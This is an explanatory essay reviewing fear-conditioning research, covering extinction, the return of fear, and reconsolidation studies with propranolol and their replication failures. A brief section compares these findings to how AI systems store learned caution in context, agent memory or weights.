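# Extinction and Reconsolidation of Learned Fear, and Whether AI Systems Can Be Built to Lose Caution the Same Way

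## How associations are learned, stored and weakened

Fear conditioning is learning in which a harmless signal comes to provoke fear because something unpleasant has followed it. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov worked out the basic procedure and noticed that the learned response fades if the signal keeps appearing with nothing after it. This fading is called extinction, and it is the basis of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear under safe conditions. Extinguished fear often comes back, so researchers have long asked whether the original memory survives extinction and, more recently, whether a memory can be changed when it is recalled. A similar question arises for artificial systems that have learned caution, meaning avoidance or refusal that comes from past harm, failure or training. Their makers may want to weaken that caution or to make sure it lasts.

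In a simple fear-learning experiment, a volunteer sits in front of a screen with electrodes on one wrist. A blue square appears for eight seconds, and the volunteer gets a mild shock just before it disappears. After a few rounds, the square alone makes the volunteer tense. The square is the cue (conditioned stimulus) and the shock is the aversive outcome (unconditioned stimulus). Most human experiments add a control cue, such as a yellow square, that is never followed by a shock. People react a little to anything that appears on a screen, so researchers subtract the response to the yellow square from the response to the blue one to remove that reaction.

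### Measuring fear in people

Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, ran a version of this with striped patterns in place of squares, and recorded three responses at once. For skin conductance, electrodes on two fingers pick up the change that comes with sweating; the score is the highest value in the seven seconds after the cue appears, minus the average of the two seconds before. For the startle reflex, a burst of loud noise makes the volunteer blink, and electrodes under the eye record how hard. People blink harder when they are afraid. Stated expectancy is simpler: the volunteer moves a cursor along a scale from "certainly no electric stimulus" to "certainly an electric stimulus". (Rats and mice get no scale. Researchers usually time how long they freeze.)

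These measures can disagree. In the Amsterdam experiment, 18 students saw two patterns so alike that they could not work out which one came before the shock. Their expectancy and skin conductance did not differ between the patterns, yet they blinked harder at the one that came before the shock. Among 16 students who could tell the patterns apart, expectancy and skin conductance did differ. Sevenster and colleagues conclude that skin conductance depends on conscious knowledge of what predicts the shock and that startle does not. The groups were small, and the direct comparison between them on skin conductance was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), so I would not rely on this experiment alone.

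Earlier work supports separating startle from expectancy and skin conductance. Telling people that the shocks are over removes the difference in expectancy and skin conductance, but not in startle. The beta-blocker propranolol, given around the time of a reminder, reduces startle and does not affect the other two.

In *Measuring fear*, Constantinou, Purves and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem person by person, using two orange circles as cues for 73 young adults. Skin conductance and stated expectancy correlated at 0.14 across the learning phase and 0.21 across extinction, neither significantly different from zero. The correlation was stronger early in extinction (0.33). By the last third of extinction, the volunteers hardly expected a shock more after one circle than after the other, but afterwards they still rated the old danger cue about three points more unpleasant on a nine-point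 scale. Whether they had lost their fear therefore depends on which rating is used. Measures can also differ in how quickly they show learning. In *Generalized expectancy of threat in threatening compared to safe contexts*, skin conductance differed between the contexts after a single presentation of each, while expectancy ratings differed only after the entire learning phase.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

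In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an association grows and shrinks, and it remains the usual starting point. In its simplest form:

change in V = learning rate × (λ − V)

V is the strength of the association, roughly how strongly the square makes the volunteer expect a shock. λ (lambda) is the value V moves toward, which is 1 on a trial with a shock and 0 on a trial without one. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the volunteer expected. With a learning rate of 0.3, each trial closes 30% of the gap between V and λ.

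| Trial | After the square | V before | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shock | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | shock | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | shock | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 4 | shock | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 5 | shock | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 6 | nothing | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.58 |
| 10 | nothing | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 15 | nothing | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

So V reaches 0.83 after five pairings, falls to 0.14 after five trials with the cue alone, and is down to 0.02 after ten.

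In the original equation, as Pearce and Bouton (2001) explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, the learning rate is the product of two numbers, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for the character of the outcome. More importantly, the V inside the bracket is the sum of the associative strengths of all the cues present on the trial. Suppose the blue square already stands at 0.83 and a triangle now appears beside it, followed by the usual shock. The error is only 0.17, so the triangle gains 0.05 instead of the 0.30 it would have gained on its own. Leon Kamin found this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. In another effect, overexpectation, the learner is trained on two cues separately until each is close to 1, then sees them together, followed by a single shock. The learner expects nearly 2 and gets 1, so both associations weaken even though a shock followed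 every trial. On this account, an association weakens whenever the outcome falls short of what the learner expected, and extinction is the simplest example.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a form of gradient descent, the family of methods that engineers use to train neural networks by stepping downhill on an error. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the rule by minimizing the squared prediction error, (λ − V)². The slope of this error with respect to V is −2(λ − V), so a small step downhill changes V by an amount proportional to (λ − V), as the rule specifies. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that builders of early network models often matched the rule by using the Widrow-Hoff delta rule, an error-correcting formula from engineering.

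A fixed learning rate is a simplification that cannot explain one well-known finding. If the volunteer sees the blue square many times before the first shock, later learning is slower. Under the rule, those early trials should have no effect, because V and the outcome are both 0 and there is no error. One repair is to let the learner track its uncertainty and learn less as it grows more confident. In the textbook's version, a learner whose initial uncertainty equals the noise in the outcome starts with a learning rate of 1/2, then moves to 1/3, then 1/4. This explains the slower learning. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) points out that it does not explain the return of fear.

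That failure matters most here. In the rule, extinction is erasure. V rises and then falls, and nothing else records that the shocks happened. A volunteer at 0.02 is almost indistinguishable from one who has never had a shock, and a single new pairing would bring the first to 0.32 and the second to 0.30. Real extinguished fear returns far too readily for erasure to explain it. The main rival idea is that extinction leaves the old association at 0.83 and builds a second one, worth about −0.81, that predicts safety. Both accounts predict a calm volunteer at the end of the session. Their predictions differ only later, when circumstances favour one memory over the other. Some newer models allow for both erasure and a second association by having the learner infer which of several hidden situations it is in.

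### Forgetting, extinction, disrupted reconsolidation and avoidance

Under the rule, V stays constant between trials, whereas real memories take time to settle. A new memory becomes stable in the hours after learning through a process called consolidation. Kida (2018), in *Reconsolidation/destabilization, extinction and forgetting of fear memory as therapeutic targets for PTSD*, reports that the cellular part takes a few hours to a day and requires nerve cells to switch on genes, while a slower reorganisation across brain regions takes three to four weeks in rodents. Recalling a settled memory can make it temporarily changeable again. It is then restabilised through reconsolidation, which also requires gene activity.

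Suppose several volunteers learned about the blue square last spring and all of them look at it calmly today. At least four quite different histories could explain their calm.

Passive forgetting is distinctive because it happens without a reminder, so it needs no further contact with the square. *Mechanisms of Forgetting* lists the classical explanations: the trace decays, other memories interfere with it, or it survives but the available cues fail to retrieve it. Pure decay seems doubtful, because it would be expected to continue during sleep. *Visual memory* describes an old experiment in which students forgot over time while awake but showed no additional forgetting once asleep. "Passive" may also be a poor word, since Kida reviews evidence that the growth of new nerve cells in the hippocampus actively clears fear memories in mice.

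Extinction, by contrast, requires showing the square many times, or once for a long time, without a shock. Most researchers think it creates a new memory of safety that suppresses the old fear.

Disrupted reconsolidation starts with a brief reminder, usually one presentation of the square. An intervention, in most experiments a drug, then interferes while the memory is restabilising. If this works, the original association itself is weaker and does not have to be suppressed. Researchers distinguish this from extinction by giving a drug that blocks the storage of memories. After a brief reminder, the drug leaves the animal less afraid at a later test. After prolonged exposure, it leaves the animal more afraid than untreated animals, because it has blocked the new safety memory. At intermediate exposures, which Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020) call "limbo" in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms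 Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, the drug has no effect.

The length of a suitable reminder also varies. In the rodent work that Kida reviews, three minutes back in the chamber where the shocks took place was enough to make an ordinary fear memory changeable, but old or strong memories took ten, and thirty minutes produced extinction. Age and strength are therefore boundary conditions, which determine whether a reminder makes a memory changeable. Vaverková and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the theory, which is that no independent marker shows that a memory has become changeable. Researchers infer that it has when the drug works and can always blame a boundary condition when it fails, so the theory is in some danger of being impossible to disprove.

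Avoidance can look like recovery even when the association has not weakened. A volunteer who has learned to press a button that cancels the shock may sit calmly with V still at 0.83. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* describes an earlier experiment in which removing an established avoidance response brought the fear back. A plausible reason is that the volunteer credits the button for the missing shock and learns nothing about the square, an effect that Dunsmoor and colleagues discuss as protection from extinction. Avoidance does not always impair extinction, however, as *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports.

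### Where an artificial system keeps what it has learned

AI memory researchers have borrowed much of this vocabulary. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier survey that lists consolidation, updating and forgetting among memory operations. *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats such terms as conceptual motivation, useful for drawing distinctions, and not as a separate storage technology. Asking where a lesson is physically stored and what can alter it is safer than taking the terms too literally.

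*AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides a language model's memory into three parts: its weights, its context window and an external store. The weights are the numbers set during training. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, usually the current conversation. The external store includes agent memory, which is text or records that the model can consult in later tasks. For example, a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, might have once wiped a customer's files with a cleanup command and should now ask before using it.

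If the lesson is only in the conversation, as a warning the user typed, new text alone can change it. A later message can qualify or cancel the warning. The warning also stops having any effect when the conversation ends or grows so long that the warning drops out of the context window. None of this changes the model's weights.

A lesson stored in an agent's memory outlasts the conversation. The agent, or a person, writes a note about the wiped files, and the note stays until one of them edits or deletes it. Deleting the note erases it completely, which nobody has shown to be possible for a human fear. But the note affects behaviour only if a search finds it and puts it into the context window, so the agent can repeat the mistake while the note is still intact. Recall may make a memory in the brain changeable, but reading a note does not do this by itself; the system has to include a step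 that writes something back. *Learning to Remember* includes failures among the experiences that agents store, and raises the question of whether any such memory improves later behaviour or is merely recalled.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could use examples in which the agent stops and asks. Gradient descent would then adjust the model's weights to reduce the error on those examples. This is the setting closest to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but V was one number for one cue, while a model has billions of weights that serve many tasks. The weights contain no separate entry for the cleanup command that an engineer could remove, and training that weakens this habit may disturb others. Some designs avoid part of the problem by freezing the original weights and storing new material in a small set of added ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes such additions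 as modular and reversible, though their effectiveness depends on how well they fit with what the frozen model has already learned.

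## Extinguished fear that comes back

In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), Pavlov describes a demonstration he gave during a lecture. He had already taught a dog to expect food when a metronome ticked, so the ticking alone made it salivate. During the lecture, he ran the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without giving food. The dog salivated less and less, until it produced only 3 drops and took 13 seconds to start. Pavlov went on lecturing, and when he ran the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog produced 6 drops and started after 5 seconds.

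Nothing had happened in those 23 minutes to rebuild the reflex, so Pavlov concluded that extinction could not have destroyed it. He ruled out tired glands because the same glands keep working through a whole experiment as long as food follows the sound. He settled on inhibition, meaning that the reflex survives but something suppresses it. He also found that extinction can continue after the response has reached zero. Further presentations of the sound without food produce no visible change, but the reflex then takes longer to recover.

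### Four routes back

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, turned this idea into the theory that most researchers now start from. He compares an extinguished cue to an ambiguous word. "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range, and the listener uses the surroundings to tell which. In the same way, the blue square first means "shock" and then, after extinction, also means "no shock". Both meanings stay in memory and compete, and the context determines which one the volunteer retrieves. Context includes the room, the effects of a drug and the time that has passed. The "no shock" meaning depends much more on the context in which the volunteer learned it than the "shock" meaning does.

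The clearest evidence is renewal, the return of fear outside the context where extinction took place. In *Theta coupling within the medial prefrontal cortex regulates fear extinction and renewal*, 20 rats learned to fear a tone in one box and underwent extinction in a second. They froze very little at the tone in the second box but froze again when they heard it back in the first. Fear also returns, though less strongly, in a third box that the rat associates with neither shocks nor safety, so leaving the extinction box is enough to bring it back. Long extinction does not prevent renewal. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats had eight pairings of cue and shock followed by 84 presentations of the cue alone. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of these and stayed calm for the rest, but the cue frightened them again in the original box.

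Spontaneous recovery needs only a delay after extinction. In Bouton's laboratory, the response could be as strong on the first test trial as at the end of the original learning, though usually not on the second. He treats this as a kind of renewal in which time is the context that has changed. If he is right, a reminder of extinction should reduce both spontaneous recovery and renewal. His colleague Cody Brooks gave rats a brief extra signal at various points during extinction and again just before the test, and both effects were weaker. This suggests that the safety memory survives the delay and that the response returns because the rats fail to retrieve it.

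In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the rat a few shocks without the tone after extinction, and the tone frightens the rat again at the next test, often a day later. Pavlov had seen the same effect with food and acid. In most of Bouton's experiments, this worked only if the rat got the shocks in the box used for the later test. The rat comes to fear the box, and that background fear revives its fear of the tone. The same background fear has much less effect on a cue that has never gone through extinction, so the two fears don't simply add up. An extinguished cue seems to be unusually sensitive to background fear because the rat can still retrieve the cue's earlier association with danger.

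Of the four effects, rapid reacquisition has the least consistent results. When the experimenter pairs cue and outcome again, relearning is sometimes much faster than the original learning, as in experiments on rabbits that learned to blink at a signal. This is good evidence that some of the original learning survived extinction. In fear conditioning, however, relearning after long extinction can be slower than the original learning, which seems to suggest the opposite. Bouton's explanation is that the animal is still retrieving the safety memory, and relearning is indeed less slow when the animal is moved to a different context. He also proposes that a recent pairing reminds the animal of the period when pairings were common. When he mixed paired and unpaired trials in experiments with food, animals responded strongly just after a pairing and weakly just after a cue on its own.

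The four routes may not share a single mechanism. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* reviews work in which damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of the hippocampus, abolished reinstatement but not spontaneous recovery or renewal, while damage to the hippocampus itself abolished renewal but not reinstatement. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* offers a rival account of spontaneous recovery, in which the extinction room acquires an inhibiting effect that fades with time. If so, waiting should add less fear when the test takes place somewhere else, because the fading inhibition is tied to the extinction room. The modellers knew of no experiment that had tested this.

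### Spontaneous recovery in people

Most of these results come from rats. In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 242 studies in which adults learned a fear, went through extinction and later met the cue again. They did not preregister the review. They also did not pool the results in a meta-analysis, because nearly every study added its own manipulation and there was no common measure to combine. They therefore judged which way the studies lean, but gave no overall estimate of how much fear comes back.

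In the typical two-day experiment, the volunteer returns about 24 hours after extinction and sees the cues again without shocks, often eight times. Many of the brain-imaging studies use pictures of a lamp lit in different colours as cues.

It is unclear how recovery changes with a longer wait. Drawing on animal work, Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) report in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* that recovery grows with the time since extinction and shrinks as extinction is repeated. They think this makes sense for an animal that lives on fruit or nectar, which should give up on an empty feeding site and try it again later. In people, Anderson and colleagues tentatively conclude that recovery is strongest after one day. One study found less recovery after four weeks than after one day, and another found less after two weeks. But the four-week study tested the same volunteers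 twice, and the first test gave them some extra extinction. A third study found more fear after a week than on the same day. Few studies have compared delays, so the animal result may still hold for people.

The clearest difference between patients and healthy people is in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). One study compared combat veterans who had PTSD with their identical twins who had not served, and with veterans without PTSD and their twins. Fear returned only in the veterans with PTSD and not in their twins, so the problem probably came with the disorder and was not inherited. Most other studies of PTSD had similar results, although one with 226 participants found no difference. The evidence of a difference is slight for other anxiety disorders and for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

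Some of the disagreement may come from the way researchers calculate recovery. Many use an "extinction retention index", which compares the response at the test with the response during learning. Suppose a volunteer's extra reaction to the blue square was 0.8 during learning, 0.1 at the end of extinction and 0.2 the next day. The final response is only 25% of its level during learning, which makes extinction look like a success, but it is twice its level at the end of extinction. An earlier review that Anderson and colleagues cite found 16 versions of the index in 37 studies, and many of them correlated only weakly when applied to the same data. A researcher who can choose among 16 formulas has a good chance of finding one that gives a positive result. Many experiments also test some volunteers for renewal before testing them for spontaneous recovery, and the first test may distort the second.

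### Two memories in the brain

Three brain regions appear in almost every account of extinction. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, links the cue to the aversive outcome. The hippocampus, just behind it, supplies the context. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, is thought to restrain the amygdala when the safety memory is active. *Patterns of Coupled Theta Activity in Amygdala-Hippocampal-Prefrontal Cortical Circuits during Fear Extinction* (Lesting, Narayanan and colleagues, 2011) describes much the same roles in mice.

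The human evidence for the prefrontal part is weaker than textbook diagrams suggest. In *Neural reinstatement reveals divided organization of fear and extinction memories*, Hennings, McClay and colleagues (2022) point out that a large meta-analysis did not find the ventromedial region consistently active during extinction. They looked for the fear and extinction memories separately. Volunteers saw a different picture of an animal or tool on each trial, first with shocks for one category and then without. The next day they saw the pictures again in a scanner. In 24 healthy adults, pictures from the shock phase brought back their original activity patterns most strongly in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an upper region. Pictures from extinction did so in the ventromedial region, though some of the fear patterns reappeared there too. In 24 people with PTSD symptoms, the extinction patterns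 reappeared in the upper region, where the fear patterns were.

Scanners track blood flow, which changes slowly. In *Representational dynamics during extinction of fear memories in the human brain*, Pacheco-Estefan, Bouyeure and colleagues (2025) used faster signals from electrodes already in the brains of 49 epilepsy patients in Paris and Guangzhou for medical reasons. The patients saw a hair dryer, a fan and a toaster, each over a short background video. At first, two of the objects were dangerous, meaning that a loud scream and a frightened face followed them half the time. In the extinction phase, one of these two became safe and the other stayed dangerous. In the final test, there were no screams. Each phase had its own set of videos, so the researchers could track how the brain registered the context. After every trial, the patients rated how threatening the object had seemed.

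Earlier studies had mostly linked theta waves, a rhythm of roughly four to twelve cycles per second, with fear, and the researchers expected the dangerous objects to produce more theta in the amygdala during learning. They found no difference. During extinction, theta was stronger for the safe objects, starting a little over a second after the object appeared. It rose above baseline for the object that had just become safe and fell below baseline for the one that was still dangerous. The researchers interpret this as a safety signal, but it seems to apply only during extinction, since the object that was safe from the start produced no such difference during learning.

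To study context, the team measured how much more similar activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex was between two showings of the same video than between showings of different videos. During extinction, activity in this region differed between videos while the object was on the screen. Patients with larger differences tended to show more of the original fear pattern, relative to the extinction pattern, when they later saw the changed object in the test (a correlation of 0.57 in 16 patients). Pacheco-Estefan and colleagues suggest that when the brain ties extinction closely to particular surroundings, it stores extinction as an exception and the original memory remains the rule. This fits Bouton's theory well.

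This result is fragile, however. The correlation for the object that had always been safe was 0.40, which was not significant but is hard to distinguish from 0.57 with so few patients. A pattern of activity in the temporal lobe returned, but in the test the patients did not rate the changed object as significantly more threatening than the one that had always been safe. In a separate analysis, though, 19 patients rated the changed object as safer on trials where more of its extinction pattern reappeared.

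### Relapse after exposure therapy

Anselme and Güntürkün cite earlier studies in which 19% to 62% of patients who benefited from exposure therapy later relapsed. Bouton's theory offers a simple explanation. A patient who has lost a fear of dogs in a therapist's office is like the rat in the second box, and the fear can return in a park because the park is a different context.

The dog used in therapy is also rarely the one that caused the fear. In *Spreading the reduction of fear*, Wong (2025) reviewed 39 experiments on whether extinction carries over from one stimulus to another. When volunteers go through extinction with the original cue, they usually lose most of their fear of similar things as well. In one experiment, people who had stopped fearing a picture of a typewriter showed little or no fear of the sound of one. But extinction with a merely similar stimulus, such as another dog,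 carries over poorly, both to the original and to other similar stimuli.

One explanation treats each stimulus as a set of features. Suppose a large black dog with a loud bark bit the patient, and the therapist uses a small, quiet black dog. The patient learns that blackness is harmless. Because the therapy dog was neither large nor loud, those features remain frightening, and a large brown dog will set off the fear. Wong finds that extinction with several similar stimuli has also shown only limited carry-over so far, although this explanation seems to imply that therapists should use many different dogs.

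Varying the surroundings during extinction follows the same logic, since a safety memory formed in several places should be easier to retrieve in a new one. The results are discouraging. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 43 people went through extinction in several contexts, in one new context or in the context where they had learned the fear. Startle responses recovered in all three groups.

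Another idea is to give the cue a pleasant meaning, which researchers call counterconditioning. In *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues (2025) taught 48 volunteers to expect shocks with pictures from one category, either animals or objects. Half then had ordinary extinction. The other half could earn €0.50 each time a picture from that category appeared, if they reacted quickly enough to a signal on top of it. The next day, the extinction group's pupils again widened more at the danger category than at the safe one, but the reward group's did not. The reward group had also shown more activity than the extinction group in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to rewards, and less in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

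The evidence for this benefit is thin. Missing data left only 15 people per group in the main comparison, and several key tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to reach significance. The groups did not differ in skin conductance. Across the wider literature, Anderson and colleagues list two studies in which counterconditioning reduced spontaneous recovery and three in which it did not. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Bouton describes rats that learned to associate a tone with shock and then with food. Their fear returned after a few more shocks, because the food had given the tone a second meaning without removing the first.

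Bouton suggests including an occasional pairing during extinction. If a recent pairing reminds the animal of the dangerous period, pairings scattered among many harmless trials should stop doing so. In his experiments, following one extinction trial in eight with food slowed later relearning, although the response also faded less completely. In a small study by Anderson and colleagues, a scream followed a quarter of the extinction trials, and the volunteers still showed little return of fear a week later. A therapist could hardly use occasional dog bites to treat a fear of dogs, but a patient with social anxiety might deliberately risk an occasional rejection.

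Researchers have not firmly established how well these laboratory results predict patients' outcomes. In one PTSD study, the patients who responded well to exposure therapy were also the ones who kept their extinction in the laboratory, but in two studies of people with spider phobia, the return of fear in the laboratory did not predict how the therapy turned out. The drug d-cycloserine, which researchers had hoped would strengthen extinction, had little effect in laboratory tests of whether fear returns. It has also disappointed in clinical trials, so in this case the laboratory and clinical results match.

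### Whether the old memory also weakens

Fear that returns after extinction is often weaker than the original fear. Its return shows that some of the old memory survived, but not necessarily all of it. Extinction may both add a safety memory and weaken the old one.

Partial recovery alone does not show whether extinction weakened the original association. The volunteer in the earlier example had an association of 0.83 after learning, then acquired a safety memory worth −0.81. Suppose she responds at 0.60 the next day. Extinction may have reduced the old association to 0.60, with the safety memory now inaccessible. Or the old association may still be at 0.83 while a little over a quarter of the safety memory remains active, since 0.83 − 0.23 is also 0.60. The second possibility is quite likely in practice, because volunteers usually return to the same room and the same electrodes, which remind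 them of extinction.

Varying the amount of extinction is more informative. If every harmless trial removed a little of the old association, longer extinction should leave less of it to return. In one of the rat experiments that Bouton reviews, renewal was as strong after 100 extinction trials as after 20. In another, rats that had learned to press a lever for heroin and cocaine went through 20 sessions of extinction in a different box. When returned to the original box, they pressed about as often as they had when extinction began. These results are hard to explain if extinction erases much of the original association, although a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

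Weakly learned fear may not always return on its own. Pavlov reported that well-established reflexes always recovered their full strength eventually, but that reflexes still forming sometimes needed new pairings before they came back. Most human experiments use a few mild shocks in a single afternoon, so some of the fear they extinguish may be closer to a reflex that is still forming.

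## Blocking reconsolidation with a drug

Extinction seems to leave much of the old fear in place, so researchers have looked for a way to weaken the fear itself. The first hint came in 1968, when Misanin, Miller and Lewis taught rats to fear a burst of white noise by following it with a shock to the feet. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes how they then gave the rats electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain that causes a seizure. A seizure right after learning disrupted the memory, but one a day later had no effect, which fitted the usual view that a memory is fragile only while it consolidates. However, rats that heard the noise again just before the delayed seizure lost the fear.

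Few researchers pursued this until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) replaced the seizure with a drug, in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. The drug, anisomycin, stops cells from making the new proteins that a new memory needs to last. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes the procedure. Rats learned to fear a tone, and the next day they heard the tone alone in an unfamiliar box. Immediately afterwards, the researchers infused anisomycin into the amygdala. When the rats heard the tone again a day later, they behaved as if they had forgotten what it meant. The result was the same when the reminder came 14 days after learning.

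Other rats had the infusion without hearing the tone first, and their fear was intact. Anisomycin is toxic, so without this control the simplest explanation would be that it had injured the amygdala or dulled the rats' fear in general. Either effect would also have appeared in the rats that had no reminder. The control also makes it unlikely that the memory was still consolidating a day after learning. The drug worked only within a limited time after the reminder, since an infusion six hours later had no effect. These results don't show whether the rats that stopped freezing had lost the association or had become unable to retrieve it.

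One way to check whether a drug is only speeding up extinction is to try to bring the fear back. In 2004, Duvarci and Nader used the tests that normally revive extinguished fear and found neither spontaneous recovery nor reinstatement. *A Naturally-Occurring Histone Acetyltransferase Inhibitor Derived from Garcinia indica* describes a thorough version of this check with another drug, garcinol. The researchers tested the rats the day after the reminder and again a week later. They then gave the rats three shocks in a new box, tested them the next day, and finally played the tone in a box the rats had never seen. The loss of fear lasted through every test. Extinguished fear would probably have returned in at least one of these tests, so the drugs were doing something other than speeding up extinction.

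### Propranolol and the startle response

Anisomycin would be severely toxic to people at the doses that cause amnesia in rats. Propranolol is much safer. It blocks beta receptors, which respond to adrenaline and noradrenaline and help start protein production inside nerve cells. In earlier work with rats, infusing propranolol into the amygdala after a reminder weakened learned fear.

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, tested whether propranolol could block reconsolidation, using 60 volunteers over three days. On the first day, the volunteers saw two pictures of spiders, eight times each, and learned that one of them usually came before a shock. On the second day, 20 of them took 40 mg of propranolol and 20 took a placebo, without knowing which, and then saw the shock-paired picture once without a shock. The other 20 took propranolol without this reminder. On the third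 day, everyone saw each spider ten times without shocks, which is an ordinary extinction session. They then received three unannounced shocks, meant to reinstate the fear, and saw each spider five more times.

The propranolol and placebo groups startled equally at the reminder, so the drug did not work by keeping people calm during it. On the third day, the placebo group still blinked harder at the danger spider than at the safe one. The people who had taken propranolol before the reminder showed no significant difference between the two spiders, even on the first few trials, and the three shocks did not bring one back. Those who had taken propranolol without a reminder had normal fear, and it returned after the shocks. They served as the same kind of control as the rats given anisomycin without the tone.

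After taking propranolol, the volunteers who had stopped startling at the danger spider still rated a shock as likely when they saw it. They had learned that the spider predicted a shock, and they remembered it. Kindt and colleagues suggest that the drug disrupted a fear memory in the amygdala and left a factual memory in the hippocampus untouched. That would be close to ideal for a patient. Someone who had been attacked in a car park could still describe the attacker to the police and choose a better-lit route home without feeling terror.

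The same split limits what the experiment can show. The volunteers still knew everything they had known before, so "erasing" a memory wrongly suggests that they lost part of their past. The finding also rests almost entirely on startle. Although the paper's full title refers to erasing fear responses, Kindt and colleagues write that the memory may be either erased or unavailable, and that no behavioural test can distinguish between the two.

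### Failures to reproduce the result

Kindt's laboratory repeated the effect many times, and in 2017 its members could cite at least 11 successful studies. But the best-documented failures to repeat it come from the same laboratory or from close collaborators, so hostility to the method or unfamiliarity with it cannot explain them.

Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, gave 44 students propranolol before a reminder of the learned fear. When the first 24 showed no effect, the researchers changed the instructions to make the missing shock more surprising, but the next 20 showed no effect either. On the third day, the students still blinked harder at the spider that had been paired with a shock, even after 12 presentations without one. Extinction had also failed, at least as measured by startle, although the students' expectation of a shock fell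 as usual. Because the work began as pilot studies for a larger project, it had no placebo group, and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot rule out a small benefit from the drug.

*In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt, 2017) describes an experiment with two danger cues, pictures of a spider and a gun. The researchers reminded each volunteer of only one. If propranolol had worked, the volunteers would have startled less at the picture they had been reminded of, but the 39 people in the analysis startled equally at both. However, their startle responses to the danger cues and the safe cue had barely differed at the end of learning, and extinction failed again. The paper also mentions unpublished pilot experiments with 51 people in which propranolol had no effect.

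*Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) reports a preregistered experiment in Leuven with 60 people in four groups, including a placebo group and a group with no reminder. All four groups still startled more at the danger spider on the third day, and propranolol did not prevent the fear from returning after extra shocks. The researchers give several possible reasons. A shock had followed the danger spider every time, which may have made the memory unusually strong. The volunteers had also become wary of the safe spider by the third day, and some groups had startled little at the reminder.

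*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments, with 91 volunteers. It repeated a later Amsterdam experiment, from 2014, that varied the length of the reminder, but it replaced the original pictures of a spider and a gun with coloured patterns. Everyone took propranolol after the reminder. One group was expected to lose its fear and two to keep it, but on the first trial of the third day none of the three startled more at the danger picture than at the safe one, apparently because startle at the safe picture had gone up, not because fear of the danger picture had gone down. Even so, the researchers had no group with clearly preserved fear for comparison, and they call their conclusions limited.

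In three of these four failures, startle did not show extinction, which is about the most dependable effect in fear research, so startle may not have been measuring learning well in those volunteers. The Leuven experiment is harder to dismiss. Its researchers had excluded 13 people whose startle showed no learning, and they did find extinction when they compared the danger spider with the noise alone. Its groups of 15 were small, but the original effect was so large that groups of that size should usually detect it. Most likely, the effect in healthy volunteers is either much smaller than it first appeared or depends on something that nobody has identified.

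### A prediction error of the right size

Researchers who believe in the effect argue instead that the failed reminders never made the memory changeable. On this view, reconsolidation exists to keep memories up to date, so a memory becomes changeable only when the reminder contradicts it enough to produce a prediction error. If the error is too small, the reminder only brings the memory to mind, and if it is too large, a new memory starts to form, as in extinction.

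Most of the support comes from two experiments by Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, described by Stemerding and colleagues. In the first, from 2013, some volunteers had seen the danger picture three times, always with a shock. When they saw it once more with a shock the next day, they expected the shock, and propranolol had no effect. Other volunteers had received a shock only one of those three times. The same reminder surprised them, and propranolol worked.

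In the second experiment, from 2014, the first presentation was harmless and every second one came with a shock. A single harmless reminder the next day was therefore what the volunteers expected, and propranolol had no effect. Two harmless reminders broke the pattern once, and propranolol sharply reduced the fear response. Four reminders broke the pattern repeatedly, and propranolol again had no effect, although the fear had not extinguished either. If this is right, a therapist who shows a patient one reminder too few or two too many could miss the window in which the drug works.

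The experiments differ in how often the shock followed the danger cue, which should affect how surprising a harmless reminder is:

| Experiment | People | Shocks during learning | Harmless reminders | Startle after drug and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindt and colleagues | 60 | most trials | 1 | no longer higher for danger cue |
| Bos and colleagues | 44 | 6 of 8 trials | 1 | still higher for danger cue |
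| Schroyens and colleagues | 39 | 4 of 5 trials | 1 | still higher for danger cues |
| Chalkia and colleagues | 60 | 6 of 6 trials | 1 | still higher for danger cue |
| Stemerding and colleagues | 91 | 3 of 6 trials | 1, 2 or 4 | no difference between groups |

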